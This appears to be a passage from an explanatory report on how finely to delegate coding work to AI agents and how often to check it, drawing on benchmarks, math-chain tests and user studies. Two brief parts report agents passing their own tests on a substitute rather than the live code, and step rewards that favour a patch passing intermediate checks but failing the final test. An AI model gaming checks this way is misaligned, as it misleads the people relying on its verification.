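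As ε falls, the penalty for checking only at the end changes more than the best interval does. On a 100-step job at ε = 0.049, checking only at the end takes about 15,800 units, compared with 231 for checking every ten steps. At ε = 0.0049, it takes 170, compared with 131 for the best schedule, a check every 25 steps. Delegating the whole job at once can therefore go from extremely wasteful to somewhat wasteful while the best interval is still only a quarter of the job.

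### The tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the law on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. At each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. Each answer depends on the one before, and a program can check it immediately. In calibration runs, the model's error rate was 0.049 per step. That implies a 45% chance of completing a chain correctly without checks, and the model did so on 51 of 100 new chains.

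The researchers then counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. A program did the checking, without mistakes. Of the intervals they tried, those requiring the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. The match for checks counted as 16 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula's totals for *k* = 8 and *k* = 16 are within 0.5% of each other. For checks counted as 1 step, the predicted total for *k* = 4 was 24.4 and the measured total was 24.2.

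In another test, the researchers fixed a rule for choosing a checking policy before seeing the evaluation data. The job had to succeed at least 90% of the time, and each check counted as 0.874 steps, based on the measured number of tokens used to ask the model for a yes-or-no verdict. This rule gave a policy of checking every four steps. On 100 new chains, that policy used the fewest steps, counting checks, of any that met the target, with one failure and an average of 25.2 steps, exactly as forecast.

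These results show that the formula predicts the amount of work well when its conditions hold, and the researchers designed the experiment to meet most of them. Multiplying and adding several times in a row gives the same result as multiplying and adding once with different constants. The researchers computed those constants without counting that work, so the verifier could check four steps with a single calculation, a shortcut that code reviewers don't have.

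Even in these chains, the error rate varied sharply from one point to another, so a single ε described only the average. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the rate stays between a lower and an upper limit whatever has happened so far, the expected cost lies between the formula's values at those two limits, though this is less useful when the limits are far apart. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, 32.5% of first hours end in failure. After one failure the task is probably a hard one, and the chance of failing again is 56%. An agent that lacks a piece of information, such as the date format in the charity's files, may fail every time until somebody supplies it, in which case rolling back and retrying costs money without fixing the problem.

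### When checking costs more for larger pieces

The law charges the same *c* for checking one step as for checking sixteen. Suppose instead that a check costs *f* + *vk*, where *f* is a fixed part and *v* is the cost of examining each step. The expected total becomes

*T*(*k*) = *n* × (1 + *v* + *f*/*k*) × (1 − ε)^(−*k*)

If *f* is zero, the interval *k* appears only in the last factor, which grows with *k*, so the best interval is one step. This holds for any error rate above zero because longer segments then save nothing on checking and only add rework. Zhao and colleagues note the same result. Batching saves only the fixed part of a review, so any savings from larger delegations depend on how big that part is.

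When a check has both a fixed cost *f* and a cost *v* per step examined, the best interval is the one from the original law with *c* replaced by *f*/(1 + *v*). With *f* = 4 and ε = 0.049, the best interval is 7.1 steps when *v* = 0, 5.4 when *v* = 1, and 4 when *v* = 3.

In the payment-library example, checking one of the eight subtasks took the developer six minutes, and reviewing all eight together took 25. A straight line through these two figures gives a fixed 3.3 minutes per review plus 2.7 minutes per subtask. If each subtask has a 5% chance of a mistake and the agent's ten minutes count as much as the developer's, the best interval between checks is about two subtasks. If the agent's time isn't counted, the best interval is about four. It isn't longer because a mistake anywhere in a batch means reviewing the whole batch again.

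In real reviews, the fixed part includes putting other work aside, remembering what the agent was supposed to do, fetching the changes and starting the application. Running the full test suite is also part of it, since that takes about as long for one changed line as for a thousand. The time spent reading the changes is roughly proportional to their length.

The time needed for some parts of a review can grow faster than the amount of work being reviewed. Eight subtasks have 28 pairs that might conflict, and sixteen have 120. Checking one subtask at a time avoids only some of this work, because somebody still has to compare the eighth with the seven already accepted. Frequent checks save time more clearly in fault-finding, because a mistake from several subtasks ago may have spread through everything done since. If this extra work adds *wk*² to the time for each check, long intervals become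 inefficient even with a perfect agent. The checking time per step is then *f*/*k* + *v* + *wk*, which is lowest at *k* = √(*f*/*w*), or ten steps when the fixed part *f* is ten minutes and *w* is 0.1. A reviewer can save time by skimming a large change, but will miss errors as a result.

There is little direct evidence on how much of checking time is fixed and how much grows with the amount of work. Zhou and colleagues tested their model in a study with 48 people. A single confirmation took 38% less time when participants checked along the way than when they checked once at the end, so checking time depends on the amount of work being checked. But total confirmation time rose, which wouldn't have happened if checking time were purely proportional to the work, so there must be a fixed part as well. Those participants were looking at screenshots of shopping carts, image edits and a cooking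 game, and the split for code could be quite different.

The law also suggests different intervals for different verifiers. A type checker that finishes in a second can run after every edit. A harness should run a twenty-minute check, such as opening the application and clicking through every page, less often.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

So far, the verifier has never been wrong. Zhao and colleagues also give a formula for one that is. Let *a* be its false-acceptance rate, *r* its false-rejection rate and *t* the number of checks that a step has to pass. If any check fails, the agent tries the step again. When the checks err independently, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

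*q* = ε*a*^*t* / [ε*a*^*t* + (1 − ε)(1 − *r*)^*t*]

The numerator is the chance that an attempt is wrong and passes every check. The denominator adds the chance that it is right and passes. The average number of attempts per accepted step is one divided by the denominator.

In the earlier example of 100 changes, where ε = 0.2, *a* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1, 6.5% of the accepted work was wrong after one check. A second independent check reduces that to 1.9% and a third to 0.5%. In a chain of eight such steps, the chance that at least one accepted step is wrong is 42% with one check per step, 14% with two and 4% with three. Going from one check to three also raises the average number of attempts per step from 1.3 to 1.7 and the average number of checks per step from 1.3 to 5.1. Each additional check multiplies the odds that accepted work is wrong by *a*/(1 − *r*), so it helps only if the verifier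 accepts wrong work less often than right work.

Repeated checks help far less when they all miss the same faults. Suppose that 20% of wrong changes contain a fault that no check of this type can detect, and that each check accepts 6.25% of the other wrong changes. A single check still accepts 25% of all wrong changes, as before.

| Checks a change must pass | Wrong share of accepted work, independent mistakes | Wrong share of accepted work, shared blind spot |
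|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 0.15% | 7.1% |

With the blind spot, the second check helps slightly and later ones do harm, because each additional check rejects another tenth of the correct work while faults in the blind spot always pass. (This assumes false rejections are independent.) Tests the agent writes itself can share its blind spot, as with the charity's dates. Asking the same model to review the work three times may do little more than asking it once. A verifier with access to something different, such as a file of known birthdays, helps more than several more reviews of the same kind.

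An agent without a verifier can attempt each step several times and keep the most common answer. Zhao and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of attempts per step must grow with the logarithm of *n*, and that a perfect check of each step removes this growth. Voting fails when a wrong answer is the most common one.

Light, imperfect checks can make thorough ones less frequent. In the earlier example of a 16-step job with ε = 0.049, a perfect check takes as much effort as four steps. If tests that take 0.1 steps of effort also run after every step, accepting a quarter of the wrong steps and rejecting 2% of the right ones, the error rate among accepted steps falls from 4.9% to 1.3%. The best interval between perfect checks then rises from 7.1 steps to 14.6, and the total effort for the job falls from 36 steps to 28. Harnesses that test each feature and bring in a person at the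 end work roughly this way. They depend on that person finding the errors the tests missed.

### When the reviewer has to find the fault

Under the checkpoint law, any error means discarding the whole segment. A person would normally spend time finding the faulty step in order to keep the correct work before it. Zhou and colleagues base their model on the sequence they had observed in users: confirm, diagnose, correct and redo.

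Let *i* be the last step the user has verified and *j* the step after which the next check takes place. *V*(*i*) is the smallest expected time still needed from *i*, assuming the best choice of later checks. If each activity takes the same time at every step, the expected time when the next check comes at *j* is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error by *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × diagnose + correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

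where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The user always spends time confirming. If all is well, the job continues from *j*. If the first error is at *m*, the user reads every step from *i* + 1 to *m*, explains the correction and waits while the agent redoes the steps from *m* to *j*. The job then continues from *m* − 1, the last step known to be right. The original version allows every time and every probability to differ by step. An algorithm solves it backwards from the end of the job, where there is always a check.

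In the published example, the agent has five steps, which it gets right with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step or check. The example leaves out the time to explain a correction, since the user has to correct every error under any schedule. Solving the recurrence puts the first check after step 2 and, if that passes, the next after step 5. If the user finds that step 2 was wrong, only step 1 counts as verified, and the next check comes after step 3. Zhou and colleagues list the choices as 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 5, which match this schedule if the first number in each pair is the next step to be done.

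This schedule adds an expected 7.5 units to the time for the first run, compared with 9.0 for a check after every step and 9.7 for one check at the end. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable, and a mistake there would spoil the three steps that follow. The last three are reliable enough to check together. Neither an evenly spaced schedule nor the basic form of the checkpoint law accounts for these differences in reliability.

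A developer rarely knows the probabilities in advance. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious estimate and updating it from experience. For example, an estimate of 80%, weighted as if it came from ten earlier trials, rises to 90% after ten successes in a row, and the recommended checks become less frequent. If the agent changes its plan, the algorithm recalculates the schedule for the remaining steps.

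The recurrence depends on four assumptions, which suit some coding tasks better than others. One is that results are clearly right or wrong. This holds for a failing test but less so for a confusing design that works.

Another assumption is that the user doesn't know the task well and so reads from the beginning of the segment to find the fault. A programmer can often find it faster by testing a version from the middle of the run, then repeating this on the half that contains the mistake. With 16 steps, this takes four tests, while reading in order could mean checking all 16. Zhou and colleagues expect a similar saving from activity logs that group small actions under larger headings. Faster diagnosis reduces the time lost when checks are further apart, although the agent still has to redo the work after the fault.

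The model also assumes that a mistake makes every later state wrong until someone corrects it. In a job of separate bug fixes, one bad fix may leave the others intact, so early checks save less work.

Finally, in the model, a passed check means that everything before it is correct. But in the group's own preliminary study, users missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, sometimes because they expected the agent to correct itself later. The charity's developer could make the same mistake by testing the parser on 25/12/1990, seeing the right date and accepting the subtask. If a wrong date turned up later, the developer would first look for the fault in the steps after that check and not find it.

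## Experiments that change only how the agent receives its task

When a developer splits a job into smaller pieces, the agent often gets more explanation too. A benchmark can keep the job and its requirements the same and change only how the agent receives them. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same 61 programming tasks in three ways. The tasks in their benchmark, FeatureLoop, come from 34 public code repositories in five programming languages.

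In one task, the agent extends Excalidraw, a drawing program, in six stages. It adds a menu for creating new shapes from existing ones, makes the menu create a connected shape, and then makes the connector reroute when the user drags either end. Later stages add shape conversion, blur effects and clipping. Most of the 61 tasks are shorter. The longest has eight stages, but 33 have only two.

The three arrangements are:

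- **All at once.** The agent receives every requirement in the opening request and works in one session.
- **In stages.** The agent receives the first requirement, responds, and then receives the next in the same conversation and workspace. Nobody reports failures to it.
- **In stages with failure reports.** After each response, a program runs the tests. If something fails, an AI model describes up to two visible problems as a user would, and the agent can revise its work twice before the next stage.

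All 2,196 runs used Claude Code as the harness. A run succeeded only if every requirement passed the same final tests, which the agent never saw, and the program's original features still worked.

| | All at once | In stages | In stages with failure reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks completed, all 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| Tasks completed, GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Tasks completed, Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
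| Average tokens per run, all 12 models | 6.9 million | 12.1 million | 17.8 million |
| Average tokens per run, GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 million | 8.2 million | 8.9 million |

Every model completed more tasks when given them in stages than when given them all at once. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.1 to 18.6), and failure reports added 12.4 points (95% interval 8.3 to 17.1). The evidence for any one model is weaker, because each model attempted each task only once per arrangement. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tasks only in stages and 5 only when given them all at once. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

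The gain also depended on the kind of software. When the requirements came in stages, success rose from 50% to 83% on the seven tasks involving code libraries, but only from 26% to 27% on the seven browser applications.

### What the three arrangements leave mixed together

An agent that receives requirements in stages gets smaller portions, but it also gets more turns and uses more computation. The average run used 75% more tokens when the requirements came in stages than when they came all at once, and GPT-6 Astra's runs used five times as many. Part of the increase probably comes from the agent rereading a longer conversation at every call. Feng and colleagues did not test giving the agent all the requirements at once and then a few extra turns to recheck its work, so their results cannot show how much of the 11-point gain comes from the smaller portions.

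When the models received the whole task at once, they used 17 million tokens per completed task, including tokens from failed runs. They completed more tasks when they received the work in stages, but each additional completed task took about 46 million tokens.

FeatureLoop's tasks also suit division unusually well. FeatureLoop presents each task as an ordered series of requirements, whereas a developer with a large job has to work out the order. Of the 147 later requirements, 32 shared little with the previous one beyond the product or repository. One task, for example, combines a check on a web-server module with a function for formatting durations, so dividing it separates two small, largely unrelated jobs.

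Failure reports give the agent information as well as extra turns. The run records suggest that the gain came from runs in which the agent received at least one report. Without a report, the agent works under the same conditions as in the plain staged arrangement. Of the 469 successful runs in the arrangement with reports, 369 received none, close to the 378 successes in the plain staged arrangement. The other 100 succeeded after at least one report, which is roughly the size of the whole gain. The records can't show whether the description of the failure helped or whether "check that again" would have worked as well.

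Producing the reports would also take a person a good deal of time. In FeatureLoop, software found the failures and wrote the reports. The models received 1,723 of them for a net gain of 91 completed tasks, or about 19 reports per additional task. A developer doing this work would have to try out the program after every stage, including those that turned out to be correct.

### Repairs that fail and features that break later

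The agent seldom fully repaired a stage after receiving a failure report. Of 733 stages that failed after its first response, 113 passed within two revisions (15.4%, 95% interval 9.2% to 23.5%). The first revision repaired 95 stages, and the second repaired 18 of the remaining 638 (2.8%).

The agents kept editing the faulty code instead of returning to a checkpoint, so the low repair rate doesn't measure how well rolling back and starting again would work. It does suggest that after one failed repair, a developer should consider something other than sending a second report of the same kind.

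The 15.4% figure partly reflects how Feng and colleagues counted. A stage passes only when all earlier requirements pass too, so one unrepaired fault from the first stage can make every later stage fail. Nine TypeScript tasks accounted for 354 of the 733 failed stages but only 14 of the repairs. In the other tasks, the agents repaired 99 of 379 failed stages, or 26%. Each report described at most two problems, so some stages had faults that the agent was not told about.

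Features that worked could break later. Feng and colleagues followed 642 cases in which a requirement had passed and a later stage tested it again. The requirement failed a later check in 73 of them (11.4%). None of GPT-6 Astra's 57 cases failed, while 13 of Grok 4.6's 46 did. In one run on NextChat, a web application for chatting with AI models, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a report, then introduced a crash in the second. It added features for four more stages without fixing the crash, and only one of the six requirements worked at the end.

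Checking each subtask only when it is finished is therefore not enough. A developer who delegates incrementally also needs to rerun the earlier tests after each new subtask, which adds to the work of small steps unless the tests are automatic.

The agents' own tests often missed the failures. Feng and colleagues reviewed 263 unsuccessful runs that had failure reports. In 198 of them, the agent had skipped a relevant check of what the user would do, or had tested a substitute. For example, one agent successfully tested an internal merge function while the live service still used the old code. The review covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents skip such checks and still succeed.

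### Sixteen linked mathematics problems

Zhao and colleagues tested small steps on problems with clear right answers. They linked problems from the MATH-500 benchmark into chains of 16, in which each problem depends on an earlier answer. GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 70 chains in several ways.

| Arrangement | Correct final answers | Chains with every link correct | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
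| Whole chain in one call | 65 of 70 | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One problem at a time, with the full history | 67 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One problem at a time, with only the needed information and a check of each answer | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

In the last arrangement, the model made a separate call to accept or reject each answer. It solved every chain, using about two and a half times as many input tokens as a single call for the whole chain. Dividing the work without checking it produced only two more correct final answers than the single call and used 27 times as many input tokens. The unchecked arrangement also gave the model a much longer history to read, so comparing it with the checked one doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

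The difference between 65 and 70 is small. If the two methods were equally reliable, all five disagreements would favor the same method about one time in 16. For chains with every link correct, there are six disagreements, and all six would favor the same method about one time in 32.

The single call was already very reliable. It got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains, which implies an error rate of about 0.6% per problem. At that rate, if a check took as much work as one problem, the checkpoint law would give an interval of about 13 problems between checks, which is nearly the whole chain. If wrong final answers could be recognised, and each new attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, repeating the failed chains would bring the average to only about 1,410 input tokens, not counting the checking itself. In mathematics, an answer key makes it possible to recognise wrong answers,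 but real assignments rarely come with one.

### Very long tasks with known steps

Because errors compound, small improvements in reliability matter most on long tasks. Cutting the error rate from 0.5% to 0.05% per step raises success on a ten-step task from 95% to 99.5%, and raises the task length an agent completes correctly half the time from 138 steps to nearly 1,400. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests how well standard models and "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, carry out long sequences of steps in a synthetic task.

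*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system that divides a task into the smallest possible subtasks, with one step per call. MAKER corrects errors by voting and discards answers whose structure suggests a mistake. The paper acknowledges that a million separate calls create a million places to fail, but argues that errors in small, separate steps are much easier to detect and correct than errors inside one enormous call.

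A simple voting rule shows why this can work. Suppose the harness repeats a call until one answer leads by *k* votes. If each answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers agree, the worst case for voting, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / [1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*]

At a 1% error rate and one step per call, a million-step job would fail about 64% of the time with a lead of three votes and 1% of the time with a lead of four. The table shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance of completing the whole job correctly.

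| Steps per call | Lead required | Calls | Steps worked, including repeats |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 million | 4.1 million |
| 10 | 7 | 0.9 million | 8.7 million |
| 50 | 31 | 3.0 million | 148 million |

Larger pieces take more work because an error anywhere in a piece makes that vote wrong. Beyond 68 steps per call, a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one, and more voting makes the result worse. In practice, wrong answers to long pieces often differ from one another, so the table overstates how much work larger pieces take.

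Even here, ten-step pieces can take less total work than single steps, because each call adds fixed overhead, such as reading the instructions and the current state. This happens when the overhead exceeds the work of about 1.4 steps. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) similarly cautions that the smallest subtasks aren't always best, and recommends experiments to find how much to combine them in each setting.

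Small steps work best when it is known beforehand how to divide the task. One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a simple rule determines each move from the current position. Each call to the model therefore needs very little context, and because each move has one right answer, a program can count votes by comparing the answers directly.

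Software seldom has these properties. In the charity's import job, someone has to choose the eight subtasks and decide what information each one needs. Two correct parsers will rarely have identical code, so a harness would have to compare their behavior. The finished parts also have to agree about shared data. On nine FeatureLoop tasks, every model failed even with failure reports, and inconsistent data or state between components was the main cause of 35 of the 108 failed runs on those tasks. On tasks that at least one model completed, it was the main cause of only 4 of 155 failures. Dividing the work more finely wouldn't remove such faults, because they come from how the parts fit together.

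Robotics offers a more direct test of how often to check. *Agentic Robot* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model divides an instruction into two to five subgoals, another moves a simulated robot arm, and a third watches camera images to judge whether each subgoal is complete. The system outperformed the movement model alone by 7.4% on long tasks, but it added planning, checking and recovery moves together, so the gain can't be attributed to checking alone. In the same study, checking every two seconds instead of every second lowered accuracy by 1.2% and reduced computation by 48%. This is consistent with the checkpoint law's prediction that intervals near the best one give similar results, though the test used older and much weaker models than GPT-6 Astra.

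### Rewarding steps or results in training

Companies that train AI models face a similar choice. Outcome supervision rewards a model when its final result is right, while process supervision also rewards or penalizes individual steps. These methods affect what a model learns, but how often a user should check the trained model is a separate question. A user can check each step of a model trained with outcome supervision, or delegate a whole task to one trained with process supervision.

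Outcome labels are easy to get when an answer key or test suite exists, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that they can reward flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Two early studies of mathematical reasoning, by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023), argued for scoring each step, which is called process supervision. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) credits both with showing that process supervision is superior, but Uesato and colleagues' result was more mixed. They found that final answers were about equally accurate with outcome feedback and step-level feedback, though step-level feedback led to better reasoning.

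Later work has focused on the difficulty of getting good step scores. Having people label each step is expensive. A cheaper method has the model finish the problem many times from a given step and scores the step by how many attempts reach the correct answer. A wrong step can therefore score well if the model usually recovers from it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier methods for learning step scores from final results often failed to locate the faulty step. It proposes training a model to check individual steps using only final results as labels.

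Bad step scores can mislead researchers as well as models. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the choice of training data and the quality of the labels can distort conclusions about how well a model reasons. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) cautions that step-by-step rewards without limits on the whole solution can make training less stable and encourage needlessly long reasoning.

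Even accurate step scores can favour the wrong choice if they don't reflect the final goal. Suppose a coding agent can patch an old parser or rebuild it. The patch passes all three intermediate checks but fails the final test. The rebuilt parser fails the first intermediate check but passes the other two and the final test. An agent rewarded only for intermediate checks would choose the patch, which earns three points instead of two. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, in general, step rewards are safe only if every action that maximises their expected total also maximises the expected final result. If two actions tie on step rewards, the agent may pick the worse one.

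One solution, potential-based shaping, rewards the agent for changes in estimated progress as well as for the final result. If a step raises the estimate but leads nowhere, the agent loses the extra reward when the estimate falls. If the estimate is set to the same value at the end of every run, the extra rewards add up to the same total whichever route the agent takes, so only the final result determines which route is best.

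## Experiments with people supervising agents

FeatureLoop's tasks came already divided, and software did the checking. Studies in which people do both jobs are more realistic but harder to interpret.

### Developers who chose how to divide the work

Kumar and colleagues compared incremental and one-shot delegation most directly. In early 2025, they watched 19 professional developers at Microsoft use Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33 open issues, in code bases that most of them had recently contributed to. Sessions lasted about an hour. Some developers delegated in one shot, and others worked incrementally.

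The developers dropped four issues for outside reasons, such as doubting that the issue was valid. They solved 16 of the other 29, although six of those fixes still needed configuration or tests after the session.

| | Incremental | One-shot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Issues solved | 83% | 38% |
| Average prompts per issue | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Requests for code that included expert knowledge | 64% | 47% |

The success rates appear without counts. If every solved issue belongs to one strategy or the other, the only counts that fit are 10 of 12 issues for incremental delegation and 6 of 16 for one-shot. If the strategy made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. This calculation treats the issues as independent, although the same developer may have worked on several. Two fewer successes would have lowered the incremental rate to 67%.

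Because the developers chose their own strategies, the 45-point gap doesn't measure the effect of splitting a task. A developer who already knows how to fix an issue can divide it easily, and would probably do better with either strategy. The bias could also run the other way. One developer delegated self-contained issues whole and split those that touched several parts of the code, so the incremental group may have had harder issues. Another began with one-shot delegation and guided the agent more closely once it made mistakes, so the two groups aren't fully distinct.

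In 22 issues, developers also gave the agent expert knowledge, meaning facts about the project that it couldn't get from the issue description or test output. One developer, for example, told it that the project doesn't usually set an upper limit on a version number. Developers solved 14 of these 22 issues and 2 of the other 7. They also solved 11 of the 14 issues in which they wrote some code themselves, compared with 5 of the other 15. There are too few issues to separate these factors from the size of the subtasks.

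Kumar and colleagues didn't analyse how long activities took, because participants were talking through their work as they did it. The only measure of the extra effort that came with the higher success rate is the four extra prompts per issue. This measure is rough, because a prompt can take seconds or minutes to write and follow up.

Even the one-shot developers rarely left the agent unattended, so their situation differed from leaving an agent to work alone for four hours. Across both strategies, participants watched the agent work in real time for 84% of prompts. They stopped it early in 39% of responses that involved more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones.

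Small steps make it easier to return to a checkpoint when something goes wrong, but participants rewound the conversation in only 15% of issues. Although the researchers had shown them how to rewind, they usually asked the agent to repair its previous attempt instead. One developer said afterwards that repeated repairs could waste time on the wrong path, and that it would be better to explain the task again or go back to an earlier point.

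Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests and warned against generalising from the results. Only three participants had used Cursor before, and the study counted a fix as successful if the developer was satisfied, without requiring it to pass an independent test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also several generations old, so the 38% is a poor guide to one-shot delegation in late 2026. The advantage of staged work may still hold, since much newer models also did better with it in FeatureLoop.

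*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a more recent study in which 19 people supervised agents on tasks from their own projects, each meant to take about 40 minutes. They used several agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. Because the tasks and agents varied from person to person, that study can't isolate the effect of delegation size either.

### Checks along the way and one check at the end

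Zhou and colleagues controlled when participants checked the agent's work. In the 40 trials of their preliminary study, participants looked for a fault 35 times and corrected the agent 33 times. One common fault was a mismatch between the activity log and the screen. In a travel booking, the log recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so anyone reading only the log would have missed the mismatch. One participant said that if every step needed checking, they would rather do the job themselves.

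In the main study, 48 participants, mostly regular users of language models, supervised simulated agents in three domains. In shopping, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. In image editing, it selected the wrong area, so an object stayed in the picture. In Overcooked, a cooking game, it went to the wrong ingredient dispenser. Once a participant marked the first bad step, the agent redid the work from there.

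Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with checks at points chosen by the group's scheduling model and once with a single check at the end. The two versions had different content but an error in the same position, and the order varied between participants.

| | Shopping | Image editing | Overcooked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steps | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Assumed chance of success per step | 87.5% | 91% | 93% |
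| Seconds to redo one step | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Seconds saved by intermediate checks | 47.6 | 17.4 | 49.0 |
| Reduction in completion time | 17.44% | 7.46% | 15.64% |

Overall, average completion time fell from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, or 13.54%. The differences in time saved between domains are consistent with how long it takes to redo work. Repeating every step takes 160 seconds in shopping and Overcooked but 120 in image editing, where the saving was smallest. Redo time isn't the only difference, though, because the shorter shopping task had early and late errors but none in the middle.

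The position of the error mattered more than the domain. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. They lengthened the task by 4.5% when the error came late, because the early checks had found nothing and the agent had little to redo. The 13.54% average therefore depends partly on where the researchers put the errors.

Setting the errors in advance made the comparison fairer, because no method could look better by getting a luckier run. But it also meant that the study measured the time saved when an error was already present. At the assumed success rates, about a third of runs in each domain would contain no error. Each participant had one error-free trial so that they wouldn't expect an error every time, but the main comparison used the trials with errors.

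Extra checks can only add time to an error-free run. If they added 12 seconds, about as much as they did when the error came late, intermediate checks would break even when a quarter of runs contained an error. For a 16-step task, that is an error rate of about 1.8% per step, compared with the 7% that Zhou and colleagues assumed for Overcooked. With a more reliable agent, the model would schedule fewer checks, so the loss would probably be smaller than this rough estimate suggests.

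At least 32 of the 36 seconds saved with intermediate checks must have come from shorter waits for the agent, because diagnosis fell by only about four seconds and confirmation took longer. The agent's execution took up 78% of the average trial, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. Someone who works on something else while the agent runs would gain less, and each intermediate check would interrupt that other work.

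Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred one check at the end. Most disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow, but they had no competing task to return to. Participants sometimes misjudged when checking was worthwhile. Many considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although the agent's assumed error rate per step was highest for shopping tasks.

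### Handing more of the work to an agent

In another trial, people did better when the AI did more of the work. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 students, who spent 40 minutes with each of two tools, in random order. GitHub Copilot suggested code and answered questions, but the students had to run the code and set up the project themselves. OpenHands, a coding agent, could do all of this on its own. All the students used Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent before.

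Each student used both tools for the same type of task, which was analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing code base, or fixing a bug in one. The researchers chose problems that existing agents hadn't solved alone.

| | GitHub Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
| User's minutes per correct solution | 25.1 | 12.5 |
| Minutes including the agent's work | 25.1 | 27.9 |

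The first difference, which the paper calls a 35% increase, is actually 35 percentage points, or 2.4 times as many correct solutions with OpenHands as with Copilot. The reported standard errors are consistent with 20 attempts per tool, which would mean 5 correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 50.

The saving in effort is harder to interpret. It covers only correct solutions, so it compares different students and partly different problems; for example, students solved the two data-analysis problems only with OpenHands. Chen and colleagues also counted time differently for the two tools. They counted all the time from start to finish with Copilot, but only the gaps between the agent stopping and starting again after a new message with OpenHands. This leaves out any time students spent watching the agent work,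 which one student described as just sitting there. A user with other work to do could have used that time, but the task itself took about as long with either tool.

The trial also varied much more than the size of the delegated tasks. OpenHands could browse the web, install software and run code. With Copilot, one student needed about eight minutes to get the project's environment working. Three of the four authors were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, though they tested whether the work met the task requirements rather than relying on opinion.

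These results are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues, because an agent can be better than a code assistant even if the best way to use the agent is in small steps. Kumar and colleagues' participants all had the same agent but used it in different ways. Chen and colleagues varied the tool, and let students give OpenHands as much or as little work at a time as they liked. Students often asked it to run the code, explain its changes and fix what was wrong.

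Despite the higher success rate, students on the whole didn't want to switch to OpenHands. Just over half said they understood Copilot's output better, although the overall difference in ratings could be due to chance. One student complained of getting ten files of more than 1,000 lines each and asked whether the code could have been simpler.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, directly tested how well students understood their own code. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students built a variant of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn, answered questions about their code from memory, and then added new features with only the chatbot to help.

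Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. When they had to extend the program without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for how well each student's first version worked.

Agent users who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less than other agent users. The students chose those habits themselves, so the trial doesn't show that reading every edit would have helped. Still, poor understanding may make later work slower to review, since a developer who doesn't know how a project's date parser works will need longer to judge the next change to it.

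In both trials, students used models from the first half of 2025 on tasks that took less than an hour. Professional developers reviewing large changes in familiar code might lose less understanding, or they might skim more because they feel they already know the code.

### METR's trials of AI tools

In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own mature projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial did not compare small delegations with large ones, because developers who could use AI chose how to use it.

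Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's (2026) later restatement of the result. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that the developers had forecast a speedup of 20% to 24%, and Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that they believed AI was making them faster. In a post on how it communicates its findings, METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates of their own speedup a more robust lesson than the slowdown.

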